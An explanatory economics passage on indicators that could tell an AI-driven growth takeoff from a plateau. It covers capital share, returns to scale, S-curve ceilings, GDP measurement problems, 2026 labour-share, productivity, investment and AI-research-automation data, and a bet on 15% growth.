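Capital's share of income is useful for detecting weak links, since people doing the tasks that haven't been automated would keep earning a large part of national income. But under full automation, almost all income goes to owners of capital whether the economy is growing by 30% a year or not at all, so we can't use it to distinguish a takeoff from a plateau caused by losses from size.

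Falling prices for automated goods are compatible with every column. How people spend the money they save is more informative. Nordhaus found that, among 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share. Such shifts slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but that is the direction expected if weak links limit growth.

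Coordination costs are one possible measure of losses from size, but an economy could spend heavily on coordination and still take off. In Becker and Murphy's model, coordination takes a constant share of output whether growth is fading or accelerating. A rising share would therefore be some evidence of a limit, while a steady share would be weak evidence against one. Statisticians would also have to decide how much of an AI agent's computation counts as coordination.

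Output per unit of research effort is even less helpful. If research effort rises eightfold and productivity growth doubles from 1% to 2% a year, growth per unit of research effort falls by three quarters even though the economy is accelerating. A decline in this measure is therefore not by itself a sign of a plateau, though the measure matters for calculating research difficulty and, from that, how large losses from size have to be.

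The measurement in the last row is the most direct test of losses from size. If an automated industry doubles its machines, energy and purchases, and output rises by 95%, its scale exponent appears to be 0.96. But if technology improved by 5% during the expansion, output would have risen by only 86% without that improvement, which gives an exponent of 0.89. Comparing large and small plants in the same year would reduce this problem, because the plants can use similar technology. But it would miss losses that a large economy imposes on all plants, such as those from a crowded power grid or slow courts.

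Several signs together would be more convincing than any one alone. If automated plants were running at full capacity, almost nobody worked anywhere in their supply chains, and each new plant still earned less than the one before, losses from size would be the most likely explanation.

### How early growth can hide a ceiling

Data on output alone would probably not reveal a ceiling until the economy was fairly close to it. In an S-curve, growth slows roughly in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling the economy has covered:

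$$\text{growth rate} \approx g\left(1 - \frac{Y}{C}\right)$$

Here *g* is the growth rate when the economy is small, *Y* is output and *C* is the ceiling. When output is 1% of the ceiling, the ceiling slows growth by only about 1%. If *g* is 20%, the economy grows at 19.8%.

The table shows three invented economies that start with an output of 100 and grow by about 20% in the first year. The figures in brackets are growth over the following year.

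| Year | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (19.8%) | 100 (20.0%) | 100 (20%) |
| 10 | 589 (18.6%) | 616 (19.9%) | 619 (20%) |
| 20 | 2,791 (13.7%) | 3,696 (19.1%) | 3,834 (20%) |
| 30 | 7,057 (5.2%) | 19,199 (15.6%) | 23,738 (20%) |
| 40 | 9,369 (1.1%) | 59,534 (7.2%) | 146,977 (20%) |

After ten years, all three economies are about six times their original size, and their growth rates differ by less than one and a half percentage points, a gap that a mild recession could hide. After 20 years, the economy with a ceiling of 100,000 has grown almost 37-fold and is still hard to tell from the one without a ceiling.

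By the time growth has fallen to half its initial rate, output is close to half the ceiling, so the economy has only about one doubling left. And a slowdown doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, because growth also slows between waves of automation. The indicators in the previous table could help explain a slowdown soon after it begins, because they measure what additional machines contribute.

### When GDP misses the change

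A real takeoff might not show up clearly in GDP. Statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. Trammell points out that this share tends to rise and then fall over a good's lifetime. A new good is expensive, so people spend little on it. As it gets cheaper, they buy so much more that spending on it rises. Once it is abundant, they have nearly all they want, and further price cuts reduce what they spend. Food has already gone through this cycle in rich countries.

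If each good improves slowly at first and very quickly once it is cheap, spending will always be concentrated on goods that haven't yet reached their fastest growth. In this example, machines make everything:

| Kind of good | Share of spending | Growth in output | Contribution to measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already abundant | 1% | 100% | 1.0 points |
| Affordable | 97% | 3% | 2.9 points |
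| New and scarce | 2% | 5% | 0.1 points |
| Whole economy | 100% | | 4.0% |

When the affordable goods become abundant, their output will also double every year, but by then people will spend almost nothing on them. Measured growth can therefore stay modest while one product after another becomes practically free. Baumol described the same effect, but here it occurs without any human tasks to cause it.

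Trammell would be surprised if this kept measured growth near today's rate forever. He thinks growth could look unremarkable for a while even after the world had visibly changed. Counting robots and chips or measuring electricity use would help detect such a takeoff, though a count of machines doesn't show how much people value what the machines make.

Measured growth also depends on the order in which changes happen. Suppose an economy's production of bread and books doubles. If each good doubles while it accounts for 80% of spending, measured output roughly triples. If each doubles while it accounts for only 20%, measured output rises by about 32%, even though the economy ends up making the same amounts of both goods. Spending could shift this way if income moved back and forth between people who prefer bread and people who prefer books. Trammell shows that measured growth can in principle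 take any value unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good at every level of wealth.

Real tastes and incomes don't change as neatly as in the extreme cases, so those cases mainly show why GDP shouldn't be treated as a precise measure over a period of enormous change. Moll and Imas add that GDP may not fully capture how much AI improves people's lives.

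### Readings from 2026

Workers' share of US income has recently fallen to a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of income in 2026, for the first time in any year since 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different measure.

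This is the direction expected in a takeoff, but the level is still far from Nordhaus's marker. His calculation counts everything except labour's share as capital's, so a labour share of 52.8% puts capital's share at 47.2%. At the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus extrapolated, capital's share would reach 80% in about 70 years. Reaching 80% by 2040 would require a rise of more than two points a year. Higher profits from weak competition could also explain part of the recent change.

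Productivity growth looks less dramatic. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Part of such a rise can come from using existing workers and machines more intensively. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter, when output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

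A single year of total factor productivity data is too noisy to distinguish a plateau from a takeoff. The measure could also miss a takeoff in which an automated economy grows very fast by building more machines without improving them. Output per hour would then rise rapidly while total factor productivity stayed flat. Neither measure has risen rapidly so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

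They also find that prices have risen for memory chips and other things that data centres need. This is probably because demand for these inputs to automation has grown faster than factories can expand. Higher prices could delay a takeoff, but they are weak evidence about returns to scale once new factories open.

Investment shows the clearest change. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. But by the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three quarters of the additional investment went on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%. Both figures measure one-off increases in the level of GDP from spending, accumulated since mid-2024. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation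 and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

The same simulation shows how a fall in demand could look like the start of a plateau. If the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, even though the machines would be no less productive.

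Companies evidently expect high returns on this capital. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the planned expansion would cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment by five of the largest technology companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly need outside money. One of the most useful measurements in the next few years will be whether the investment earns enough to justify further expansion.

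AI's contribution to research is changing much faster than anything in the national accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. Claude rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

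The figure measures who does the work, not how fast research progresses. Suppose the tasks Claude led used to take up 26% of all research time. If Claude now finished them instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

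Outsiders have trouble checking whether AI research is accelerating inside a company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the question at Anthropic with unusual access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of it to avoid helping competitors. Some of the earliest signs of a takeoff may therefore appear in data that economists can't see.

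### A bet on 15% growth

Moll's bet has a much clearer test. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if US real GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems too.

Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Ho staked $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Both bets have odds of four to one, so each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

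The bet is a good test of whether explosive growth is imminent, but a poor test of whether growth will eventually plateau. If growth started at 2% in 2026 and doubled every three years, it would reach 15% in about 2035, and Moll would win even though a takeoff was under way. He could also lose if automation caused a short burst of growth that soon ran into weak links. And because the bet uses official GDP, those expecting fast growth could lose even if machines had made many goods almost free.
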